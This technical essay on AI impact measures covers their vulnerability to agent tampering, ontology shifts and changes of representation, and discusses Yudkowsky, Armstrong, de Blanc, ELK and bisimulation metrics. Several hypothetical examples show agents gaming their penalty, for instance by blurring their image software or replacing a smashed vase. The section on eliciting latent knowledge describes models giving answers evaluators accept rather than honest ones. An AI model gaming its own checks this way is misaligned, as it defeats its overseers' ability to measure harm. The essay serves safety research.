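One defence is to use several descriptions and take the largest penalty that any of them gives. For the river, these could be the sensor, a count of fish and satellite images of the water. If each misses a harmful plan 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all three miss it one time in a million.

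That figure is for a plan chosen without regard to the descriptions. An agent that searched through ten million harmful plans would find about ten whose harm all three descriptions missed, and those ten would be penalised less than the rest. The failures are also unlikely to be independent, because the agent usually forecasts all three readings with the same world model. If the model has a 0.5% chance of wrongly predicting that the solvent will evaporate, the chance of missing the harm is at least 0.5%, however many descriptions the designer adds.

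Separately trained networks may not supply much independence either, since the better ones may all place the broken vase next to the intact one.

Taking the largest penalty across descriptions can also block many harmless plans. If the penalty under each description wrongly blocks 10% of harmless plans, and these errors are independent, using ten descriptions will block about 65% of them. Averaging the penalties would block fewer, but a harmful plan penalized under only one description would get a tenth of that penalty.

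### Changing the model that computes the penalty

The agent could also change how the penalty is calculated. In Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the AI calculates the penalty with its own probability module, $P'$. They consider that the AI might modify this module or, less directly, the preprocessing that prepares the module's inputs.

In the earlier example of the robot with the box, the short path earns 1 and breaks the vase, the detour earns 0.9, and the penalty for a broken vase is 0.5. Suppose the robot can also give up 0.02 of its reward to raise the blur setting of its image software until broken and whole vases look the same. If the penalty is calculated from the software's output after this change, the robot can take the short path without a penalty and score 0.98, which beats the detour.

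If the definition is fixed, the robot evaluates this plan using the model as it was before the change. That model still predicts a broken vase, so the plan scores 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48, and the robot takes the detour. Armstrong and Levinstein want $P'$ defined abstractly rather than by a label equivalent to "the output of that box over there", because somebody can always alter the box.

They also consider an argument that no special protection is necessary. An AI committed to low impact should want its future versions to have a low impact too, so it would leave the module alone or replace it with one at least as strict. They don't find this fully reassuring. The argument works only if the AI judges the change by its present penalty, and the fixed definition has to guarantee that it does. They add that a penalty the AI calculates for itself is not a utility function, and that an agent whose goal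 is not a utility function will tend to change that goal if it can.

In a real system it may be hard to tell what the definition should cover, because some of the agent's probability estimates may be implicit in other parts of the program. If the designers fix the main module but treat the blur setting as an ordinary camera control, the robot can change the penalty without touching anything they protected. A fixed calculation also needs inputs, and a robot that can point its camera at the ceiling can change those inputs without altering any software.

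Freezing a trained network, as Turner and colleagues did in SafeLife, is the closest equivalent to fixing a definition. This stops the agent from changing the network, but it also preserves every error the network had when training stopped. An agent that keeps learning can drift towards situations in which those errors make the penalty too low. Retraining the network would correct some of them, but even an update meant only to fix errors can change what the penalty measures.

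## What happens to the measure when the agent's world model changes

An agent can also change its penalty unintentionally as it learns. A warehouse robot with no motive to cheat may improve its predictions by learning how crates fall or by classifying objects into more useful categories. But if its penalty refers to variables in its old model, the penalty may now measure something else, or nothing.

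Forbidding the model to change would limit what the agent can do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites a proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent that starts with a crude model will therefore probably have to revise it as it becomes more capable.

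### Penalties that vanish and penalties that reach their maximum

In the Arbital article on low impact, Yudkowsky describes two ways in which better physics could disable a penalty. Suppose the penalty adds up how far each atom is expected to move, compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. If the AI then adopts a model that contains only quarks, the sum is zero for every plan. (A physicist who learns about quarks still believes in atoms, but a program that adds up entries labelled "atom" finds none.)

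The second penalty counts the variables an action affects. An early model might have only a few causal links, so that pushing a crate affects the crate and the floor but nothing else in the warehouse. The penalty works with such a model, but it stops working once the AI learns better physics, because in a fully detailed model the count reaches its maximum for every action.

A robot might have a careful plan worth 0.9 and a careless plan worth 1. Under its original model, the careful plan affects 10% of the variables and the careless plan affects 40%.

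| Penalty after the model changes | Weight | Careful plan scores | Careless plan scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (0.1 and 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Unchanged (0.1 and 0.4) | 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0 for every plan | Any | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 for every plan | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 for every plan | 2 | −1.10 | −1.00 |

The robot prefers the careful plan only while the two plans receive different penalties. In the last row, a heavy weight might still protect the warehouse if doing nothing scores 0, because the robot will then do nothing. But if the baseline is a world in which the robot is off, switching on and deciding to do nothing also gets the maximum penalty, because even the robot's transistors slightly disturb their surroundings. Doing nothing then scores −2, and the robot chooses the careless plan.

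Tests before the change would reveal neither problem. The designers would see the robot repeatedly choose the careful plan and correctly conclude that the penalty was the cause. Yudkowsky warns that the change might come only once the AI is too intelligent for people to shut down.

In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky (2015) requires a measure to register every change to anything people might care about, without raising so many false alarms that no plan counts as low impact. The penalty on atoms fails the first requirement once the world model no longer contains atoms, and the penalty on affected variables fails the second.

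A penalty can also become too large. Yudkowsky once saw a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. If a more capable AI thinks of a scenario with a probability of one in a billion and a penalty of a trillion, that scenario alone adds 1,000 to the expected penalty, and the AI would devote itself to making the scenario even less likely. Tests on a simpler AI would not have shown this problem either, because that AI would never have thought of the scenario.

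One commenter on Arbital preferred to have the agent learn what people find problematic and avoid changing a variable if it predicted that a person would object. Even an agent that understood only the idea of a big change could learn that, say, 1% of big changes are important, and act cautiously. The reply was that a network trained this way might learn some peculiar version of "low impact" that nobody understood and that might fail the next time the agent gained new options.

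Learning to predict people's judgements has one advantage here, since people object to a broken vase however the agent represents vases. But the agent learned its predictions from examples described in its old variables, so someone has to check that the predictions are still accurate in the new ones.

### A distance for every model

Yudkowsky's suggested remedy is to define impact for every model the AI might ever adopt. For each model $M$ in some class, any two outcomes $o$ and $o'$ would have a distance $\lVert o - o' \rVert$ that obeys the standard rules. Writing $\pi_0$ for the policy of doing nothing, the penalty for a policy $\pi$ is proportional to

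$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert (o \mid \pi_0) - (o \mid \pi) \rVert\,\right]$$

If the AI models the world as atoms, the distance depends on how far atoms move, and if it switches to quarks, the same formula uses the movements of quarks. The formula should also work for cruder models, such as a grid of small cubes, so that designers can watch the AI behaving carefully early in its development.

The standard rules for a distance between outcomes are that an outcome is at distance 0 from itself and from nothing else, that the distance is the same in both directions, and that a detour through a third outcome is never shorter. These rules are far too weak to ensure a useful impact measure. For example, setting the distance between any two different outcomes to 1 satisfies all three rules in every model, but gives almost every action the maximum penalty. Whether the measure is useful therefore depends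 almost entirely on Yudkowsky's further condition that the distance should behave in an "intuitive way".

The distances in different models also have to be on comparable scales. If breaking a vase scores 1 in a model of solid objects and $10^{20}$ in a model of particles, a penalty weight tuned on the first will stop the agent from doing anything under the second. Dividing by the number of particles in the model would fix the vase's score, but in a model of the whole planet it would make that score negligible. The important variables may appear in every good model, as work on "natural latents" suggests. If so, the impact measure could calculate distance using only those variables.

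Even then, someone has to find the old concepts in the new model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses an AI meant to make as much diamond as possible, which considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. When it sees evidence for quantum physics, the simplest explanation it can find is an enormous computer, made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its camera. The AI then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe that contains the computer.

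An impact penalty restricted in the same way, to indivisible atoms, would protect the wrong universe. If the AI could also consider quantum universes and gave the atomic one a probability of one in a billion, the penalty would shrink by a factor of a billion.

It seems sensible to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. But then we have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, still counts, a question the old definition never raised. An impact measure that treats all nuclei with six protons as the same would register no impact if an agent replaced the ordinary carbon in somebody's body with carbon-14, although the radiation would kill them. A measure that counts every difference in neutrons would also penalise harmless swaps between stable isotopes. Arbital concludes that deciding such cases can require complicated information about values.

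According to the article, this problem will probably appear long before an AI makes discoveries in physics, because an AI may simply find a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. The AI could ask its programmers for help, but it would also need to find them in its new model. If it has defined programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it may conclude that no programmers exist.

A commenter on the article thought the difficulty came mostly from the example. The commenter argued that nobody would define a real system's goals by hand in terms of a fixed list of physical objects, and that whatever process taught an AI what a programmer is could teach it again under a new theory. This is a fair criticism of hand-written definitions. But relearning helps an impact measure less if the measure was meant to work without teaching the AI such concepts, and the commenter also assumes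 that relearning would produce the same concept.

### De Blanc's translation between models

In 2011 de Blanc proposed a way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one automatically. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. In each, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state after action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probabilities of what the agent observes in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and the new model. The method has four steps:

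1. Propose a translation $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second translation $\phi^{-1}$ that goes from old to new. The second need not be an exact inverse of the first.
2. Test whether each model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back.
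3. Adjust both translations to reduce the total error.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it translates into.

With $D$ for the KL divergence summed over the columns of two matrices, the error is

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

The names of the states play no part in this. Only what follows from each action and what the agent observes affect the result.

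In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A program that improved random translations step by step gave the following result, the best of ten runs:

| New cell | Translation into the old corridor |
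|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Cell 1 |
| 2 | Cell 2 |
| 3 | Cell 2 or cell 3, about half each |
| 4 | Cell 3 |
| 5 (right end) | Cell 4 |

The match is good but not perfect. If the agent steps right from new cell 2, it arrives in new cell 3. In the old model, the same step leads from old cell 2 to old cell 3, which translates back to new cell 4 with a probability of about 0.72 and to new cell 3 with a probability of 0.28. No translation can avoid such errors, because the new model has five cells and the old one has four. But the translated utility function is still 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else.

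Attainable utility is the simplest measure to translate in this way because each auxiliary reward is itself a utility function. Rewards that depend only on what the agent observes don't need translating. De Blanc considered defining ordinary goals in terms of observations but rejected the idea, because observations are only a stand-in for the changes people want and the agent may manipulate what it observes.

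A distance is harder to translate because it compares two states at a time. Suppose the old distance is the number of steps between cells. If we translate two new cells by drawing an old cell from each one's distribution and averaging the distances, new cell 3 is half a step away from itself, because the two draws differ half the time. An agent that stayed in cell 3 would then be penalized.

Wasserstein distance between the two translated distributions solves this, and gives new cell 3 a distance of 0 from itself. The steps from cell 1 to cell 5 then have lengths 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. They add up to 3, the corridor's length in the old model, so a step in the middle counts half as much as a step at either end. Nothing in the corridor justifies this difference, which comes only from the old model's mistake about its length.

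A more serious problem arises when the new model contains something the old one lacked. If the new model records whether each cell contains carbon monoxide, a gas that affects neither the robot's movements nor its sensors, then a cell with the gas and a cell without it translate into the same cell in the old model, so the distance between them is 0.

Translation could thus prevent both of Yudkowsky's failures, since quarks would translate into atoms and tiny disturbances would mostly not change the old variables. But translation keeps the old model's definition of a difference. This is harmless for the agent in the corridor, which still wants to stand at the right end, but with an impact measure it means that an agent can discover a new kind of harm and keep causing it without a penalty.

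De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it is impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and set of actions.

### When one feature becomes several

Sometimes an old feature has several good translations. Armstrong calls this "model splintering". In *Technical model refinement formalism*, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments in which they apply, and a probability distribution over those environments. A refinement covers at least the same environments and predicts at least as well. Let $q$ be the map that takes a new, more detailed environment $e^*$ back to the old environment it corresponds to. A new reward function $R^*$ carries on the old reward $R$ if

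$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*))$$

wherever the old model applied. Many functions can satisfy this, so Armstrong also asks for one that is natural or simple. If there is no single natural choice, the reward has splintered.

Suppose a robot's impact penalty depends on whether a vase is whole. In every training case, a whole vase looked undamaged, held water and was the original object, and none of these was true of a broken vase. The robot then learns to represent these three properties as separate variables. Each variable matches the old feature on all the training cases, but they differ from one another on new ones.

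| What the robot does | Penalty if "whole" means undamaged in appearance | Penalty if it means watertight | Penalty if it means the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smashes the vase and leaves it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smashes it and glues it so neatly that only a leak shows | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smashes it and buys an identical one | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A better model doesn't always cause this. *Technical model refinement formalism* gives the example of planets that do not collide, where adding a slow rotation to the model doesn't change the old predictions. Likewise, if the robot learns to measure the vase's temperature, the old penalty can stay the same.

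In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places all such cases on a continuum, from whether a car painted a new colour is still a car, which has an obvious answer, to extreme changes of ontology, where it is "really not clear what to do".

A commenter on the TurnTrout post about world state was less worried, arguing that concepts such as "cat" and "vase" don't become meaningless when an ontology changes because "there is no ontological change without a translation". That may well be true, but the vase has three translations, and calculating a penalty requires choosing one. A cautious designer could use the translation that gives the largest penalty, but this would block some repairs and replacements that the owner would welcome. Otherwise, the robot has to ask the owner what the vase is for.

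### Does people's sense of impact depend on an ontology?

People still seem to know what is a big deal when their models of the world change. In the TurnTrout post, Turner uses this to argue that impact doesn't depend on an ontology. He asks readers to imagine that they can go about their day without knowing what anything is made of, and that they then receive a \$20,000 bonus. He predicts that the bonus would feel just as important to them as to someone who knows about atoms. So our sense of impact does not seem to depend on the details of what we believe about physics.

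Turner reports that his sense of impact changed during an ontological crisis. While he was unsure how things such as love could exist in a world of particles, he was also unsure what was a big deal. When the crisis ended, his sense of impact returned to normal. His explanation is that people in such a crisis don't know whether anything is worth wanting, so they can't tell whether an event makes such things harder to get. If the sense of impact instead followed some fixed description of the world, a crisis about what exists should not affect it.

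This is weak evidence, since it consists of one person's memory and a guess about what readers will feel. Another explanation is that impact depends on everyday concepts such as money, houses and friends, which most people keep when they learn about particles. In that case, the bonus would feel the same before and after a physics lesson, and a crisis that put those concepts in doubt would change how it felt until the doubt passed. Turner's argument works well against measures that count particles, but less well against measures that describe ordinary objects.

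*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives a more detailed account of how people replace concepts that stop working. In this account, people form concepts as tools for getting what they value, so they can build a new concept that serves the same values. One example comes from American law, which traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Aeroplanes made this a problem, because any long flight would trespass on countless properties. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946.

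Sotala suggests that the new definition seemed right because it did little harm to landowners and made air travel possible. An impact measure based on the old concept would count a flight across a thousand farms as a thousand intrusions. A measure based on what the farmers could still do with their land would assign the flight almost no impact.

Turner liked the account but was confused by one step. To choose a new ontology, a person apparently has to ask whether it will help fulfil their values, but those values seem undefined during the crisis. The account therefore depends on something surviving the change that can guide the repair.

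Sotala replied that the deepest values do survive, because they are feelings, such as being loved or despised, safe or threatened, competent or useless. The brain may compute these feelings from simple sensory patterns, beginning with an infant's drive to make its caregivers smile, and may keep that computation fairly separate from the person's other beliefs. Learning about quarks would then not change the computation. Sotala offered this as a guess, and added that people seem to come to value some things for their own sake that they first wanted only as a means, which makes it harder to say what a new concept should preserve.

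If Sotala is right, people can repair their concepts because they have values that don't depend on those concepts. Congress could redraw the boundaries of land ownership because it knew what landowners and travellers wanted. A value-neutral measure contains no such information, so when its variables no longer apply, it provides no basis for choosing new ones. Giving an AI an equivalent of the feelings Sotala describes, computed directly from its sensors, would bring back de Blanc's worry that the agent may manipulate its own observations.

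### Checking what a variable still means

Designers might prefer to let the model change and then check that its variables still mean what they intended. With a trained network, the obvious check is to ask it questions such as "Is the vase whole?" and compare its answers with the facts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that such checks have a limit.

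They study how to train a capable AI to report honestly what it believes, including about things that people can't observe. An honest answer, in their definition, is the value that the AI considers most probable. An evaluator, who may be a person or an automatic process, scores each answer by whether it matches the evaluator's own best guess. The main theorem has three conditions:

1. The evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the situations used for training.
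2. The evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation.
3. The training is "indifferent", meaning that for all the developers know it could produce any agent that does perfectly in the training situations.

Under these conditions, training may produce an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept, instead of an honest one. The proof is that a rule that rewards true answers and a rule that rewards the evaluator's opinion give identical scores throughout training, so perfect performance can't show which rule an agent follows. A second theorem, which needs further technical assumptions, covers an evaluator who makes predictable mistakes during training. In that case, every agent that performs perfectly in training is dishonest, because repeating the mistakes scores higher than answering honestly.

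Suppose designers retrain the robot's model and then test it with questions about 10,000 vases that they can inspect. A model that reports the vases' actual condition and one that predicts the inspectors' verdicts would both answer every question correctly. Later the robot smashes a vase and puts a perfect copy in its place. When asked whether the original vase is whole, the first model answers no, but the second answers yes because the inspectors would think so. If the penalty uses the second model's answer, the robot receives no penalty for smashing the vase.

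The theorem does not give the probability of this outcome. Real training may favour honest models, perhaps because they are simpler, but developers would need a reason beyond good test results to believe this. They could also test the robot with copies they had planted themselves, which removes one kind of mistake but leaves any they haven't thought of. Friedl and colleagues suggest giving feedback based on the inside of the network as well as on its behaviour. For an impact measure, that would mean finding the part of the network that represents the vase, and finding it again after each major update.

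The proof also assumes that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. The proof therefore applies to the easier case, in which the robot still has a variable for the vase and the only doubt is whether it reports that variable honestly. If the new model contains only particles, Friedl and colleagues note that an honest answer is hard even to define, because a question about the vase refers to nothing in the model.

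## Whether an impact measure can be independent of representation

Designers would not need these translations and checks if an impact measure gave the same number however an agent described the world. Turner's 2018 requirement of ontology-invariance asked for roughly this. It could mean several things, from modest to impossible. An impact measure might give the same result:

1. under renaming, when every state gets a new label, one for one
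2. under splitting and merging, when a description draws or drops distinctions that have no bearing on impact
3. across models that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables
4. across any two models at all.

No useful impact measure can be completely independent of the model. Suppose that in one model, kicking a vase breaks it and walking round it does nothing. In another model, these effects are swapped. If kicking gets the same number in both models, then breaking the vase counts the same as doing nothing. The argument works for any two effects, so the measure would have to give every effect the same number. Complete independence is also undesirable, because if a robot learns that its cleaning fluid is toxic, the measured impact of spilling it should rise. Turner's requirement allows for this, because it covers only actions that have the same effects.

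A measure that always gives zero passes every test, so the question is whether a measure can pass the first three and still distinguish a broken vase from displaced air. Requiring invariance under renaming alone rules out many measures. If a measure is given only a list of the states, a renaming can turn any pair of different states into any other such pair. An invariant distance must then be the same for all these pairs, which leaves only the crude distance that is 0 for identical states and 1 for different ones.

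A measure needs more than the list to do better. Relative reachability, for instance, uses the transitions between states, which stay the same when the labels change.

### What the list of states can't supply

A measure that is unaffected by renaming states can still change when a state is split. Suppose a measure gives each state a weight, the weights add up to 1, and they depend only on the list of states. With two states, "whole" and "broken", invariance under renaming requires each to have a weight of 1/2. If "broken" is then split into nine arrangements of shards, the same invariance requires each of the ten states to have a weight of 1/10. But for the split to make no difference, "whole" must keep its weight of 1/2 and the nine arrangements must share the other half. No rule can satisfy both conditions, which is why relative reachability's penalty for breaking the vase depended on how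 many ways of being broken the description listed.

In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller studied a similar conflict in programs that assign probabilities with little information. A common rule, maximum entropy, spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. If a program's language has only the word "colourful", the rule gives an unknown object a probability of 1/2 of being colourful. If "colourful" instead means at least one of red, blue or green, and each of these can be true or false, seven of the eight combinations are colourful and the probability is 7/8.

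They define a legitimate redescription as a mapping from old events to new ones that preserves "and", "or" and "not" and doesn't add or remove any logical implications. This covers splitting "colourful" into three colours. They then prove that a procedure whose conclusions hold under every such mapping can conclude very little. Given only facts that are certain, it can conclude only that an event is certain, impossible, or has a probability somewhere between 0 and 1. It also can't treat unrelated things as independent by default.

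Although these theorems are about inference rather than impact, a designer who draws random goals evenly over a list of states makes the same jump from a list to a set of weights, so it isn't surprising that the result changes with the list.

As a compromise, Halpern and Koller suggest requiring invariance only under a chosen class of redescriptions. A program might have to give the same answer when "colourful" becomes "red, blue or green", but not when "red" becomes "sparrow". A designer of an impact measure could similarly require invariance under changes of units and under finer descriptions of shards, though somebody would still have to choose which redescriptions to include.

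Adding more features to the list doesn't solve the problem either. Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, proved in 1969, implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, if similarity is measured by the number of predicates two objects share. A predicate here is any way of sorting $n$ distinguishable objects into those it is true of and those it isn't. A predicate that is true of two given objects can be true or false of each of the other $n - 2$, so any two objects share exactly $2^{n-2}$ predicates.

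A house might be in one of four states: the vase is whole, the vase is whole but turned by one degree, the vase is broken, or the house has burned down. If every set of these states counts as a predicate, there are 16 predicates, and exactly 4 are true of both states in any pair. By this count, the state with the turned vase is no closer to the original state than the burnt house is.

The theorem also limits how useful Armstrong and Levinstein's very long lists can be to a designer. Three on-off features distinguish eight states, and a program could compute 256 possible on-off features from those three. If the designer lists all 256, any two different states differ in exactly 128, so every change has the same measured size. A long list is useful only because it omits most possible features or weights the listed ones unequally.

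### Minnesotan and Arizonan weather

Choosing a short list of features doesn't make an impact measure independent of representation, because more than one short list can describe the same facts. The philosopher David Miller showed this in a debate about how to measure a false theory's distance from the truth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The guess "not hot, rainy, windy" contains one error, and "not hot, not rainy, not windy" contains three.

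We can also describe the weather using "hot" and two new words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first guess becomes "not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan", which has three errors. The second becomes "not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan", which has one.

The example applies directly to impact measures. Suppose a greenhouse's heater, sprinklers and fan are on, and a robot can switch off either the heater alone or all three.

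| What the robot switches off | Changes to heater, sprinklers, fan | Changes to heater, "sprinklers match heater", "fan matches heater" |
|---|---|---|
| The heater | 1 | 3 |
| Everything | 3 | 1 |

The two vocabularies distinguish the same eight states, so switching between them only renames the states. But the switch reverses the ranking of the two actions, and no penalty weight can restore the original ranking.

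Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary, or to call "sprinklers match heater" artificial. That variable can be defined in terms of "sprinklers on" and "heater on", but someone who started with "heater on" and "sprinklers match heater" could define "sprinklers on" in the same way, as "the heater is on if and only if the sprinklers match it".

One reply is that some predicates are natural, in that they "carve reality at the joints", and others aren't. The philosopher David Armstrong thought it was up to science to discover the natural ones, and on that view the basic terms of our best physics are our best guess. Those terms may suit a theory of truth, but they would work badly for an impact measure, because a measure based on particles can't distinguish a careful plan from a careless one. A designer needs predicates that are natural at the scale of objects like greenhouses.

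A designer who isn't sure which vocabulary is the natural one could average over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests weighting each vocabulary's distances by the probability that it is the natural one. If the ordinary vocabulary has a probability of 70% and the matching one 30%, switching off the heater scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, and switching off everything scores 2.4. The two actions rank as they do under the ordinary vocabulary as long as that vocabulary gets more than half the probability. But the designer needs some basis for the probabilities, and evidence about the greenhouse's switches doesn't directly provide one.

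The logician Pavel Tichý denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. He held that a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities lie next to it. "Not hot, rainy, windy" is one step from the truth, while its supposed translation is three steps away, so on his view they can't be the same possibility. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't help the greenhouse's owner, because the robot turns the same switches whichever vocabulary its designer uses, and the designer still has to pick one.

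Raclavský argues in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude* that Miller's demand for invariance is absurd because nothing could satisfy it. If one person estimates a distance in metres and another estimates it in yards, we convert both figures to the same unit before comparing them, rather than expecting the original numbers to match.

The analogy is imperfect because converting metres to yards never changes which of two objects is further away, whereas changing the representation can change which of two actions has more impact. Converting first is still sensible. A designer can choose one vocabulary, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables, and translate every model into it. This makes the measure consistent across models, but every result then depends on the chosen vocabulary.

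### Grue, and a test for natural predicates

Armstrong and Levinstein encountered a version of this problem when they tried to get useful work out of low-impact AIs. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each AI's impact must be low assuming the other AI is off. One coordinate is useless without the other, so each AI can output its own and still count as low impact. With both coordinates, the laser can be aimed and the asteroid is deflected.

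The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working. So Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI learn general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", from cases where the other AI is off, and then apply them when it is on. But an AI could instead learn a concept such as "if the other AI is off, nothing happens, and if it is on, a nuclear war starts", which fits every case where the other AI is off but is terrible when it is on.

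This resembles a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the colour "grue". In a simplified version, an object is grue if it is green by day and blue by night, and "bleen" if it is blue by day and green by night. Someone who starts with grue and bleen would find green as contrived as we find grue, because a green object is grue by day and bleen by night.

In *green emeralds grue diamonds*, Armstrong argued that the difference between green and grue lies in the evidence we expect to find. We can learn an object's colour in a lit basement without knowing the time, but we hardly ever learn that something is currently grue without learning about its colour or the time. He also pointed out that a complicated definition doesn't make a concept unnatural. Energy is a strange sum of terms for height, speed, temperature and composition, yet it is one of the most useful concepts in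 physics.

*grue bleen and natural categories* turns this into a formula. Let $X$ be the event that it is day, $Z$ the category being tested, and $E$ the evidence. The test uses the quantity

$$\log \frac{P(X \wedge Z \mid E)\; P(\neg X \wedge \neg Z \mid E)}{P(X \wedge \neg Z \mid E)\; P(\neg X \wedge Z \mid E)}$$

and asks how much it varies with the evidence. The less it varies, the more natural the category.

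Suppose day and night are equally likely, the object is equally likely to be green or blue, and a check in the basement gets the colour right 90% of the time. If $Z$ means "currently green", the quantity is 0 whatever the check shows, so its variance is 0 and green passes the test. If $Z$ means "the colour a grue object would have now", the quantity is 4.4 when the check shows green and −4.4 when it shows blue, so its variance is about 19 and grue fails the test.

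The same test would favour the ordinary greenhouse vocabulary if each device had its own indicator light. But if the only signal were an alarm that sounded when either the sprinklers or the heater was on without the other, the test would favour the matching vocabulary. So the test can decide between two equivalent vocabularies, given the kind of evidence people expect.

Armstrong accepts that the naturalness of a category depends on the world. He imagines a planet where several green suns are always visible and a blue sun rises and sets. Diamonds there look blue while the blue sun is up and green otherwise. The inhabitants can recognise them by their hardness, so "grue" would be an ordinary word to the inhabitants. A powerful AI could change which categories are natural by hiding everything in boxes, smashing the clocks and installing bleen detectors everywhere.

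In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong tried to prevent this by fixing the evidence in advance, as an imaginary random sample of space at the moment both AIs start up. He also limited how much the variables' probabilities could differ depending on whether the other AI was on, suggesting a factor of 100. A commenter pointed out that this limit isn't safe for something like nuclear war, since it would allow the probability to rise from 0.1% to 10%. Armstrong wrote that he wasn't sure the idea was sound.

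### Comparing states by what follows from them

Bisimulation metrics avoid the choice of vocabulary by comparing how states behave rather than what they look like or what they are called. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar.

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, turned this yes-or-no relation into a distance:

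$$d(s, s') = \max_a \Big( c_R\, |r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + c_T\, W_d(P_{s,a}, P_{s',a}) \Big)$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $P_{s,a}$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance computed with $d$ as the distance between states. The constants $c_R$ and $c_T$ set the relative weight of immediate rewards and later differences. A natural choice is $1 - \gamma$ and $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. A program can compute $d$ by starting with $d = 0$ everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

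Suppose the reward is 1 per step while a vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Calculated iteratively, the distance between the two states starts at 0, rises to 0.1, then 0.19, and converges to 1. If a new description splits the broken state into nine arrangements of shards, all nine have reward 0 and none can lead back to a whole vase, so they are at distance 0 from each other and still at distance 1 from the whole vase. The metric is therefore independent of renaming, and of any splitting that doesn't affect rewards or what happens next.

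The original formula compares actions that have the same name. In two kitchens that are mirror images, "reach left" gets the cup in one and "reach right" gets it in the other, so the formula treats the kitchens as different. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) describes a "lax" version as a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there, and a matcher picks the most similar action in the other state. The matcher can answer "reach left" with "reach right", so the mirrored kitchens are at distance 0.

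The main weakness is that everything depends on the reward. Ferns and colleagues give a four-state example in which only one state can earn a reward. When that reward is zero, all four states are bisimilar. More generally, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, cite a bound for a version of the metric that follows one fixed policy:

$$\max_{s,s'} d(s,s') \le \frac{c_R}{1 - c_T}\, \max_{s,s'} |r(s) - r(s')|$$

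If no reward distinguishes the states, every distance is zero. If the reward covers only the box, the metric puts a whole vase and a broken one at distance 0 unless the shards get in the way. The metric then ignores the vase just as the reward does, which is the omission the impact measure was supposed to correct.

This collapse has occurred in practice. According to *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021), it can happen early in training, before an agent has found any rewards. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that if the reward is always zero, a network can satisfy the training objective by mapping every image to the same point.

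Liang and colleagues keep the distances above zero by replacing the actual rewards with noisy predictions of them. This can help an agent explore, but it doesn't suit an impact measure. The extra distance comes from the predictor's uncertainty, and there is no reason to expect that uncertainty to add more distance between a whole vase and a broken one than between two positions of a chair.

A designer could instead supply auxiliary rewards, including one for the vase, but would then have to choose goals, as with attainable utility. The two approaches are closely related because, for any given reward, the bisimulation distance between two states limits how much their attainable utilities can differ.

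The discount factor can also change which action has the larger impact. Suppose one action blocks a doorway, which reduces reward by 1 per step for the next five steps, while another poisons a tree, which reduces reward by 1 per step forever, starting after 20 steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the resulting states are at distances of 0.41 and 0.12 from the baseline, so blocking the doorway has the larger impact. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the distances are 0.05 and 0.82, so poisoning the tree does.

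Removing the discount is not an easy way to avoid the choice, because the whole and broken vases would then differ by 1 at every step forever, making the distance between them infinite. Zurek and colleagues work out when undiscounted distances stay finite and propose one-directional versions that are finite in more environments.

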